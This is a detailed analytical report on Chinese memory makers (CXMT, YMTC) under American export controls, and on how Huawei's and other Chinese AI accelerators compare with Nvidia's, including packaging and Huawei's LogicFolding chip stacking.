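In December 2024 BIS replaced its 18 nm test for advanced DRAM with limits on cell size and on bits per square millimetre. In January 2025 it added a limit on the number of through-silicon vias in a die, so an HBM die can count as advanced even if its cell size and density would not qualify it.

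These rules depend on what a factory makes, whereas the Entity List covers whole companies. BIS put YMTC, China's main flash-memory maker, on the list in December 2022 but left CXMT off when it added many more companies in December 2024. CXMT could therefore keep buying many American tools for its older types of DRAM. It had also built a large stockpile of tools by August 2025, according to Patel and colleagues.

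The controls affect making DRAM dies more than stacking them. CXMT's lack of EUV makes each new DRAM process harder, but Wang and colleagues note that CXMT and its packaging partners face fewer restrictions on assembly equipment. Foreign suppliers still matter for assembly, and South Korea's Hanmi had a near monopoly on HBM bonding machines until recently. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that Naura and other Chinese toolmakers are developing alternatives, but that assembly could still limit supply. CXMT's own 17.1-billion-yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of 2026.

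### What the memory shortage changed

AI data centres are buying so much memory that DRAM is short worldwide. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved production to HBM, which leaves less capacity for ordinary memory. Morgan Stanley estimates that global DRAM supply will be about 17% short of demand in 2026 and 15% short in 2027.

This has been extremely profitable for CXMT. In the first quarter of 2026 it shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, but its average price rose by about 57%. Its revenue was 50.8 billion yuan, up 719% from a year earlier, according to TrendForce. Wang and colleagues estimate that DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more per bit to make than it costs the three leaders, yet CXMT's operating margin was about 70%.

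The shortage gives CXMT a reason to put off HBM, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a better margin. But Chinese AI chip companies badly need HBM, and they have been paying several times the normal price for foreign stacks through unofficial channels. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. CXMT is also partly state-owned, and Wang and colleagues expect the government to push it towards HBM even when ordinary DRAM is more profitable.

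The following model estimates, which they published in June 2026, take that pressure into account. The last column follows from the other two.

| End of year | CXMT's wafer starts per month | For HBM | Share for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT would then have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2028, up from 1% in 2025. Its share of working stacks would be smaller if its yield stayed low. At a 40% yield, against 70% for everyone else, it would make about 7% of them, assuming equal numbers of dies per wafer. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM3E to supply less than a fifth of the AI chips that China ships in 2027.

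Long-term contracts may make it harder for CXMT to move more wafers to HBM. It has reportedly sold its output through the end of 2027, with Dell, HP, Lenovo and Apple among the first customers to be supplied. In June 2026 it signed a $3 billion deal with Tencent, and in July a five-year contract worth more than $7 billion to supply ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with server memory. Servers had already grown from 8.4% of its revenue in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025.

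Forecasts of CXMT's growth differ widely. Nomura expects its share of global DRAM output to rise from about 10% to 18% by the end of 2028, while Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 35* forecasts a market share of 11% that year. Nomura expects CXMT to start about 600,000 wafers a month in 2030, but another projection, reported by TweakTown, is 950,000.

### YMTC and XMC

YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes 3D NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. By 2022 it was making chips with 232 layers of storage cells, among the most advanced in the world. YMTC uses a method it calls Xtacking, in which it makes the storage cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then joins them by hybrid bonding. Using separate wafers protects the control transistors from the heat needed to make the storage layers and lets YMTC choose the best process for each wafer.

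According to 林, Korean media reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had licensed Xtacking for flash memory with 300 to 400 layers. Beijing has drafted export controls on the technology.

Hybrid bonding could also help with HBM, since removing the bumps leaves room for more layers. But YMTC's experience is with joining two whole wafers, and bonding whole wafers does not work well for tall stacks. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked and YMTC bonded eight wafers without matching good dies to good dies, only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the stacks would contain eight working dies. HBM makers therefore test and cut the dies before stacking them. Hybrid bonding is much harder with separate dies, and even the leading HBM makers have repeatedly postponed it.

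YMTC is also moving into DRAM and HBM, and plans to use about half of a new factory for DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Nomura expects YMTC's total capacity to grow from about 200,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to a target of 500,000 in 2031.

YMTC's subsidiary XMC already makes HBM wafers for Huawei, and SJSemi packages them. Both companies are on the Entity List. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that their capacity was large enough only for research and development. There is no public figure for their current output. Epoch AI assumes in its model that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it.

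The government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two smaller memory makers, JHICC and SwaySure, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. The technology could save them years of development, but they would still need to buy the tools and learn to get good yields from the process.

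## How do Huawei's and other Chinese AI chips compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei's most capable accelerator at the end of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has slightly more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, but about half its 8-bit throughput. On paper, Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's 4-bit throughput but only twice its bandwidth. The gap therefore depends a lot on the task. At least eight other Chinese companies design accelerators.

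### The measures that matter

Throughput is the number of calculations a chip can do in a second. One TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second, and one PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS. A throughput figure means little without its precision, the number of bits used for each number. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Halving the bits usually at least doubles the throughput, but the coarser rounding can make a model's answers worse. Nvidia also advertises higher figures that assume half of a model's weights, its learned numbers, are zero. For one version of the H100, this assumption raises the figure from 835 TFLOPS to 1,671. The figures below don't make that assumption.

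Memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that a mostly 8-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up about 300 GB. That version would need at least four 96 GB chips or two 288 GB chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read the model's weights.

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt as Huawei's Atlas 650E. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* lists eight 950DTs, 6.43 PFLOPS at FP8 and a maximum power draw of 14.5 kW. The H100 server delivers 15.8 PFLOPS and draws up to 10.2 kW. These are maximum ratings, and actual consumption depends on the workload.

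### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so computing throughput usually limits the speed of this stage.

In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from all the earlier tokens. If this comes to 40 GB per token, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second can generate at most 40 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. The limit rises to 100 tokens a second with 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and to 200 with 8.

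Serving many users together makes decode more efficient, because one reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates the break-even point for one version of the H100:

835 TFLOPS ÷ 3.9 terabytes a second ≈ 214 operations per byte

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore has to process about 214 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy. A long prompt easily provides that many, but decode needs about 214 simultaneous users. Each user also has a separate KV cache, so long conversations still strain memory bandwidth.

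By the same calculation, Huawei's 950PR needs about 300 tokens and the 950DT about 140. The 950DT is therefore much better suited to decode, even though the two chips have the same processor dies.

### From the 910B to the 950

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, in 2019. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei designed the 910B for SMIC. The 910B's official peak FP16 throughput was 80 TFLOPS higher than the original's, but CSET attributes only three-quarters of the gain to better hardware. Huawei also reduced the number of active cores, probably because SMIC had poor yields or limited capacity. A typical Ascend card of this generation has 64 GB of memory and 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth. *MindVL* (2025), a report on training a model with Ascend chips, lists both figures as weaknesses.

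Its successor, the 910C, is used in a 384-chip system that delivers 300 PFLOPS, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a 2025 speech by Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu. That is 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, or 79% of the H100's FP16 throughput. The 910C has 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

Huawei's next-generation chip, the 950, has a lower total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules, than the 910C. The 910C's is about 12,500 (781 TFLOPS × 16 bits), while the 950's is 8,000, based on its announced 1 PFLOPS at FP8. McGuire, who argues for keeping the export controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, sees this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or even all of the earlier chips.

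Epoch AI also links the 950's smaller, higher-yielding dies to a change of manufacturer. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Huawei expected to rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

For many users the 950 is still an improvement. The 910C has no hardware for FP8, so a model designed for FP8 either runs at the chip's slower 16-bit rate or has to be converted to another format. The 950 supports both FP8 and FP4, the latter at 2 PFLOPS. Huawei also used part of the smaller die for a more flexible way of running many threads at once, similar to Nvidia's, which should make the chip easier to program.

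### Why the 950 comes in two versions

Huawei sells the same dies with two kinds of memory. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, for decode and training, has up to 144 GB and 4 terabytes a second. Xu said that prefill needs less bandwidth, so customers can save money by using cheaper memory for it.

HBM scarcity is probably the other reason. The 950PR was in mass production early in 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of low-power phone memory (LPDDR). Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, which a teardown could confirm or rule out. Its evidence is a purported photograph that shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

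Nvidia also uses cheaper memory for prefill. Its RTX Pro 6000 does without HBM and has almost the same FP4 throughput and bandwidth as Huawei's 950PR.

The 950DTs in Huawei's product pages have less memory and lower throughput than the one Xu announced. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists 96 GB per chip, instead of 144 GB, for both the eight-chip server and the 64-chip cabinet. Huawei grades the chips by their number of active matrix cores, and the best grade has 36. The server's 12.48 PFLOPS at FP4 is 1.56 PFLOPS per chip, which matches the 28-core grade. The cabinet's 114.1 PFLOPS is 1.78 per chip, which matches the 32-core grade. Huawei may be using the lower grades to make use of dies with defects, or to save power.

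The 950DT has arrived roughly on time. Xu had promised it for the fourth quarter of 2026, and in June Huawei planned to deploy it in its own cloud in August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). A cluster described as the first to use the chip began operating in mid-November. The project cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and is meant for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that Huawei began selling overseas customers time on Ascend 950 clusters on 30 November.

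### The 960DT and its successors

In 2025 Huawei planned to launch a single Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. On 17 September 2026 it announced two versions with earlier launches, the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

Huawei's Ascend 960DT should have 288 GB of memory, 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 4 PFLOPS at FP4, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which cites The Register. The capacity and bandwidth are consistent with eight 12-high stacks of HBM3E. CXMT has only just begun mass-producing HBM3E, so unless Huawei finds foreign stacks, it may launch the chip on schedule but have few to sell.

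The 960PR would have 192 GB of memory, only 2.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 8 PFLOPS at FP4. ServerNews lists the Ascend 970, due in 2028, at 14 PFLOPS at FP4 and 3.6 at FP8. Xu's goals for it in 2025 were 8 and 4. On the newer figures, the 970 would slightly exceed the B300's FP4 throughput but trail it at FP8, three years after the B300 came out. The Ascend 980 would double the 970's throughput in 2029.

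### Side by side with Nvidia

The table gives peak throughput in PFLOPS, memory in gigabytes and bandwidth in terabytes per second. The figures are company specifications or reports of those specifications, not test results.

| Chip | Available | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.78 | No | No | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
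| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 96 or 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | Not given | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | No | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | No | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

Nvidia's lead depends on the numerical precision used. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at FP4 but 4.5 times as fast at FP8, because Nvidia designed the B300 mainly for FP4. The smaller ratio applies to the many models that still run at FP8.

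The H200 matters most for American policy because a January 2026 rule allows its sale to China case by case. The H200 has twice the 950DT's FP8 throughput and 20% more bandwidth. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat it before the end of 2027. If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, the 960DT would match the H200's throughput and double its bandwidth in early 2027. By then the H200 will be two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin, which will have almost nine times the 960DT's FP4 throughput.

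### What a dollar buys

Huawei's chips are cheaper, which narrows the gap. Epoch AI's comparison assumes $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT:

| | B300 | 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 throughput | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 |
| FP4 throughput per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 1 |

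At these prices, the 950DT would be a poor buy for prefill and a reasonable one for decode. It would have to cost less than $6,000 to match the B300's FP4 throughput per dollar.

The bandwidth result is uncertain because it assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, and Huawei has not published one. A 384-chip system of 910Cs reportedly sold for $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including the network, so $20,000 is at least plausible. But that sale came before Huawei raised prices in September 2026. If a 950DT costs $24,000, the B300 provides 20% more bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's eight-chip server uses a weaker grade of 950DT, which widens the gap in FP4 performance per dollar to 4.3 times at the same assumed price.

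The calculation leaves out electricity, buildings and software work. Chinese companies also cannot legally import the B300, so for most of them the practical alternatives to Huawei are another Chinese chip, an older or smuggled Nvidia chip, or computing power rented abroad.

### What tests have found

Independent tests are scarce. In the best-known one, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C achieved 60% of the H100's performance, according to McGuire, well below the 79% expected from its FP16 specifications. This is one customer's result on an older chip, and it does not measure the 950DT's performance.

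Software can affect performance more than the choice of chip. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) compares programs for running DeepSeek-R1 on the same 16 Ascend 910Bs. xLLM, the report's own program, produced about 12 times as many tokens a second as vLLM-Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular open-source program, and 1.7 times as many as Huawei's MindIE. Software also affects results on Nvidia's chips, though less. Epoch AI cites tests in which one program had almost five times the throughput of another on Nvidia's GB300 system. A benchmark that runs one side's chips with badly adapted software is therefore a poor way to compare the hardware.

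Yu's July 2026 field study describes how an outside team got two demanding models running on 16 Ascend 910s. The team needed twelve patches to the serving software and had to turn off several features that would have increased speed. Under sustained load, hardware faults occasionally crashed the service. The models eventually gave correct results, matching or exceeding a reference version on two image-question benchmarks. Yu ran no equivalent test on Nvidia chips, so the study documents the extra work but does not measure the difference in speed.

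Researchers at Tianjin University had a Huawei Ascend 950DT by November 2026. *ReWY* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.09 to 2.89 times for one training operation on the 950DT, and 1.15 to 1.81 times on Nvidia GPUs. Each figure compares new code with old code on the same kind of chip, so the figures don't show which chip is faster. The larger maximum speedup on the 950DT may only mean that the old Ascend code left more room for improvement.

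Huawei's own comparison is with a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. In March 2026 it claimed that the Atlas 350, a card with a 950PR chip, had 2.87 times the H20's throughput, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). The ratio matches the two chips' peak 16-bit specifications, 425 and 148 TFLOPS. But the H20 has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and the Atlas 350 has 1.4. The Huawei card should therefore be much faster at prefill, and the H20 much faster at decode.

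### The other Chinese designers

Huawei shipped about half of all Chinese-made accelerators in 2025. Reuters reported in spring 2026 that, according to the market-research company IDC, Huawei shipped about 812,000, Alibaba's T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each.

The table lists chips the companies had announced by early 2026. Revenue is in billions of yuan and is for 2025 unless the table gives another year.

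| Company | Design | Leading chip | Revenue | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Dedicated AI chip | Siyuan 590, 690 | 6.5 | Shanghai, 2020 |
| Hygon | GPU-style | Shensuan 3 | 14.4, mostly from CPUs | Shanghai, 2022 |
| Moore Threads | Full graphics processor | MTT S5000 | 1.5 | Shanghai, December 2025 |
| MetaX | GPU-style | C600 | 1.6 | Shanghai, December 2025 |
| Biren | GPU-style | BR166 | 1.0 | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
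| Enflame | Dedicated AI chip | L600 | 0.7 (2024) | Applied in Shanghai, January 2026 |
| Kunlunxin | Dedicated AI chip | P800, M100 | About 2 (2024, reported) | Filed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| T-Head | AI chip for Alibaba's cloud | Zhenwu 810E | Not published | Owned by Alibaba |

A GPU-style chip has many small general-purpose cores next to its matrix units, which makes it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia's chips and to support unusual model designs. A dedicated AI chip can use more of its area for matrix arithmetic, but programmers have to do more work to use it well.

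Cambricon grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Huawei used its technology in phone processors in 2017. Cambricon lost its main customer when Huawei switched to its own design. In 2025, Cambricon's revenue rose more than fivefold and it made its first annual profit. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, made mostly on SMIC's N+2 process, but that only about 20% of the dies for its best chips worked. That yield is half what was reported for the Ascend 910C in early 2025, and it makes the target look very ambitious.

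Hygon licensed processor designs from AMD in 2016 and still earns most of its revenue from CPUs compatible with Intel's and AMD's. Its accelerators use a programming model close to AMD's, so customers can adapt code from AMD's open-source software. Hygon does not report accelerator revenue separately, so its place in the AI market is hard to judge from its total revenue.

Former employees of American chip companies founded several of China's other AI chip companies. Moore Threads' founder, Zhang Jianzhong, ran Nvidia's business in China, and MetaX's founders came from AMD. Moore Threads' chips can also render graphics for games, but the circuitry for this takes up space on the chip and isn't needed in an AI data centre. The company says its S5000 has up to 1 PFLOPS of computing power, 80 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which is close to the Ascend 950PR except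 for the smaller memory. On their first days of trading, Moore Threads' shares closed more than 400% above the offer price, and MetaX's almost 700%. MetaX had sold about 25,000 GPUs by August 2025, so its share price reflected hopes for future sales more than current ones.

Biren's case shows how much these companies depended on TSMC. In August 2022 Biren presented the BR100, a two-die accelerator with 77 billion transistors, nearly as many as the H100. TSMC made it on a 7nm-class process, but stopped making advanced chips for Biren two months later, after the new American controls. Biren's BR166 is less ambitious and combines two of the company's smaller dies.

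Three large internet companies, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, back the chip designers Enflame, Kunlunxin and T-Head respectively. Tencent owns about a fifth of Enflame and accounted for more than 70% of its sales in the first nine months of 2025. Baidu built a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800s in 2025, and announced the M100 for 2026, which runs models, and the M300 for 2027, which can also train them. T-Head's first AI chips were joint designs with outside companies such as Taiwan's GUC, according to TechPowerUp, but Alibaba has since moved more of the design work in-house. T-Head's Zhenwu 810E has 96 GB of memory, as much as Nvidia's H20. An internet company can adapt its software to its own chip and guarantee a large first order, which helps a new design survive its early faults.

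Most of these companies started with foreign foundries. Samsung made the first Kunlun chip and TSMC made T-Head's. Reuters reported in 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had given TSMC weaker designs in late 2023 that complied with the American rules. The January 2025 rule on foundries made it much harder to use foreign foundries, and the designers have turned to Chinese factories, though many do not name their supplier. MetaX says the whole production chain for its C600 is Chinese.

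Foreign memory is harder to replace. MetaX's C600 and Enflame's L600 both have 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). MetaX specifies HBM3E for the C600, which no Chinese company was making in volume when the chip came out in 2025. Until CXMT can supply more HBM, MetaX and Enflame have to compete with Huawei for foreign supplies.

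## Can packaging and stacking make up for larger transistors?

Packaging and stacking have only partly made up for larger transistors so far. Huawei can build a large accelerator by joining several smaller dies in one package, and SMIC can make smaller dies with better yields. In September 2026 Huawei also launched a phone chip that stacks two dies, a method it calls LogicFolding, but it does not plan to stack an AI accelerator this way until 2030. Nvidia can use the same techniques with transistors about twice as dense.

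### Several small dies instead of one large one

A scanner can expose about 850 mm² at once, which limits the size of a die. Designers get around this by placing several dies, called chiplets, side by side on an interposer, the thin slab of silicon that also connects the processor to its memory. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two logic dies of nearly the maximum size with eight HBM stacks. An ordinary interposer contains only wiring, which is coarse enough for older factories to make.

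Chiplets appeal to SMIC mainly because they improve yield. At the defect density assumed earlier, a wafer provides about eight working 800 mm² dies, but enough working 400 mm² dies for 25 two-die packages with the same logic area. The factory tests the dies first and packages only the good ones.

The drawback is that a package can fail after the expensive parts are in it. Small losses add up, as they do in HBM stacks. If each part is attached successfully 99% of the time, only 79% of packages with 24 parts will work. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for earlier Ascend chips. If the 96 GB Ascend 950DT, which has four HBM stacks, had the same yield, five of the 25 packages would fail, wasting ten good logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. The memory would probably be the more serious loss, because HBM is so scarce in China.

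Huawei's plans depend more on packaging than on SMIC's next process. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's roadmap calls for performance to double in each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain from the Ascend 950 to the 970, while the N+4 process would increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

### What Chinese packaging companies can do

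Packaging is one of China's stronger areas because foreign chip companies have outsourced it there for decades. JCET, the largest Chinese packaging company, bought Singapore's STATS ChipPAC in 2015. Tongfu bought control of two AMD packaging plants in 2016 and still packages many of AMD's processors. Huatian, the third big company, has done mostly simpler, high-volume work.

TSMC is well ahead in the largest packages. Its CoWoS process, which Nvidia uses, allows packages of roughly 4,700 mm² in 2026, or 5.5 times the area of a scanner's exposure field. TSMC plans to reach 9.5 times that area in 2027 and 14 times, or almost 12,000 mm², in 2028. China's JCET announced in January 2023 that it was mass-producing chiplet packages of up to about 1,500 mm². That figure is old, and size is only part of the comparison, since larger packages warp more and are harder to cool. Yields would be more informative,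 but packaging companies rarely publish them.

### How LogicFolding works

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented LogicFolding in May 2026 at ISCAS, an international conference on circuits. "Geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago," she said, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*. She proposed "tau scaling", which measures progress by how much designers shorten delays rather than how much they shrink transistors.

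Tau (τ) is a wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, and it determines how quickly a signal can change the voltage at the far end. Resistance and capacitance both grow with the wire's length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. A wire that is 30% shorter has about half the delay (0.7² = 0.49). Designers can also speed up long wires by placing small amplifiers, called buffers, along them, but these use space and power.

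The slowest route between two storage circuits, called the critical path, sets a processor's clock speed. A signal has 364 picoseconds to travel this path at 2.75 GHz and 323 picoseconds at 3.1 GHz. LogicFolding moves some of the path's circuits to a second die, bonded face to face with the first, so that a short vertical connection can replace a long horizontal wire.

The double-layer design requires very dense connections between the layers. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) gives a spacing of 1.5 micrometres between bonds, or about 440,000 connections per square millimetre. The vertical connections in HBM are 40 micrometres apart, which gives about 600 per square millimetre. On one processor core, the double-layer design shortened the wiring by about 30% and more than halved the number of buffers that distribute the clock signal.

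Huawei also wants to put memory directly above or below the logic. In today's accelerators, HBM sits beside the processor, and all its data passes through the processor die's edges. Doubling the die's width and length makes room for four times as much computing circuitry but only doubles the total edge length, so each unit of computing power gets half as much memory bandwidth. Stacking logic on logic makes the problem worse, because it adds circuits without adding edge. Memory bonded to the face of the die would avoid this problem, because the number of connections would grow with the die's area.

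### The first folded chip

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. Huawei says the phone's overall performance is 42% higher, but this figure includes improvements outside the chip (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance*).

Huawei says the chip itself has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor (He rounds this to 55%), uses 41% less power in its fastest CPU core and has a 13% higher maximum clock speed. The power figure is for equal performance, so a user can't get the full saving and the full speed increase at once. In the May paper, He called the 41% a gain in power efficiency, which would mean only 29% less power. Huawei later stated the figures more clearly, as power reductions of 41% for the CPU core, 58% for the graphics unit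 and 66% for the AI unit, as Li (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*.

Much of the power saving comes from lower voltage. Huawei used the time saved by shorter wires to reduce the core's voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Switching power grows with the square of the voltage, so this change alone cuts it by about 33%.

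Those power measurements are Huawei's own, but outside analysts have confirmed that the chip is stacked. Kurnal Insights, which photographs the insides of chips, found two dies of 120.65 mm² each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The Chinese video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one of the chips open, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. It concluded that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits, while the lower die holds the input/output circuits and the cache, which is fast memory that keeps data close to the processor cores. It also concluded that SMIC makes the upper die on N+3 and the lower die on the older N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

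It is less clear how much logic Huawei has folded. Downing (2026) questioned this in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, because the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate bonded die since 2022, but Huawei's bonds are much denser, and each major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, the caches lie directly below the circuits that read from them. He's definition of LogicFolding includes memory, and she writes that this first version folds only selected critical paths. The chip is therefore good evidence that Huawei can bond a cache die closely to a logic die, but weaker evidence that it can split large amounts of logic between two dies.

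TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* finds "little new" in Huawei's approach. The investment research firm Bernstein is more impressed and estimates that the new chip narrows Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three, 凤凰网 reports. Qualcomm's plan to license the patents, which Bloomberg reported, suggests they have some value outside China too.

### Why Huawei's density figures are so high

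Huawei says that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. But Ahmad and Wagner measured only 113.4 million in the earlier chip. The main reason is that Huawei uses a different formula:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

With their measured gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 228 nm, the formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, almost exactly Huawei's figure. It assumes two transistors at every gate position, but real circuits need gaps. A NAND, a simple logic gate, has four transistors but usually takes up three gate positions, one of them for isolation, so its density is about 103 million. Ahmad and Wagner use a weighted average of the densities of this gate and a larger storage circuit.

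Huawei's density figure for the new chip also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Two full layers of N+3 would have about 310 million transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's formula, so its figure of 238 million is consistent with partial folding. If the ratio between the two methods stays the same, the new chip has about 175 million per square millimetre by Ahmad and Wagner's measure, still counting both layers.

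Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre counts both stacked dies, so each square millimetre of silicon holds only 119 million, less than before. The new chip uses 241 mm² of silicon, about 75% more than the Kirin 9030. Stacking saves space in the phone and shortens the wires, but it doesn't give Huawei more transistors from each wafer, and SMIC's advanced capacity is already scarce.

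The same counting method explains Huawei's goal for 2031, a density equivalent to a 1.4nm process, described in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Huawei Proposes ‘Tau Scaling Law’ as Post-Moore’s Framework for Future Semiconductor Development*. The target is 400 million by Huawei's own formula, or about 295 million by Ahmad and Wagner's measure. Ahmad and Wagner get 460 million for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 accelerator, when they count both of its layers.

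### Why accelerators are harder to fold

If a two-layer stack needs a working die in each layer, the yields of the two dies multiply. Two phone dies at 70% give a stack yield of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Two 800 mm² dies at 12% give less than 2%. The table uses the same illustrative defect density as before and leaves out bonding failures.

| Area of each die | Yield of one layer | Yield of two layers | Working stacks per pair of wafers |
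|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 225 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 17 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.4% | 1 |

Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss. But according to TechSoda, Huawei has concentrated on bonding whole wafers, so it can't select good dies to bond together.

These numbers could improve in other ways. At the lower defect density implied by the reported Ascend 910C yield, about 33% of stacks with two 400 mm² layers would work. Cache also tolerates defects well, because designers can include spare rows of memory cells. Huawei could also build an accelerator from several small folded stacks, though its packages would then have more parts that could fail.

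The vertical connections also need spares. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 connections through the silicon, and the space around them takes up 8% of the lower die. Huawei says fewer than 100 per million fail, which could still mean up to eight bad connections per chip, and that it can repair 99.9% of the failures. At those rates, fewer than 1% of chips would be left with a bad connection.

Heat is the other big problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds. Stacking concentrates the heat in a smaller area, and heat from one layer has to pass through the other to reach the cooler. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) argues that the shorter wires in a stacked chip also reduce heat, because chips use most of their energy to move data.

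Huawei's phone figures partly support her. At equal performance, the folded core uses 59% of the power in 62.5% of the area, so it produces slightly less heat per square millimetre than before. But accelerator buyers want more performance, and raising the clock speed or filling the second layer with arithmetic units would use up the power saving. Stacking memory above the logic is harder still, because DRAM loses its charge faster when it is hot.

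In her paper, He describes two further problems. Transistor speed varies slightly between batches of wafers, which makes it hard to synchronize two layers, and ordinary design software treats a chip as flat. She considers software that can design several layers together the most important investment of the next decade. Ahmad and Wagner report that researchers at Peking University have built a prototype for LogicFolding.

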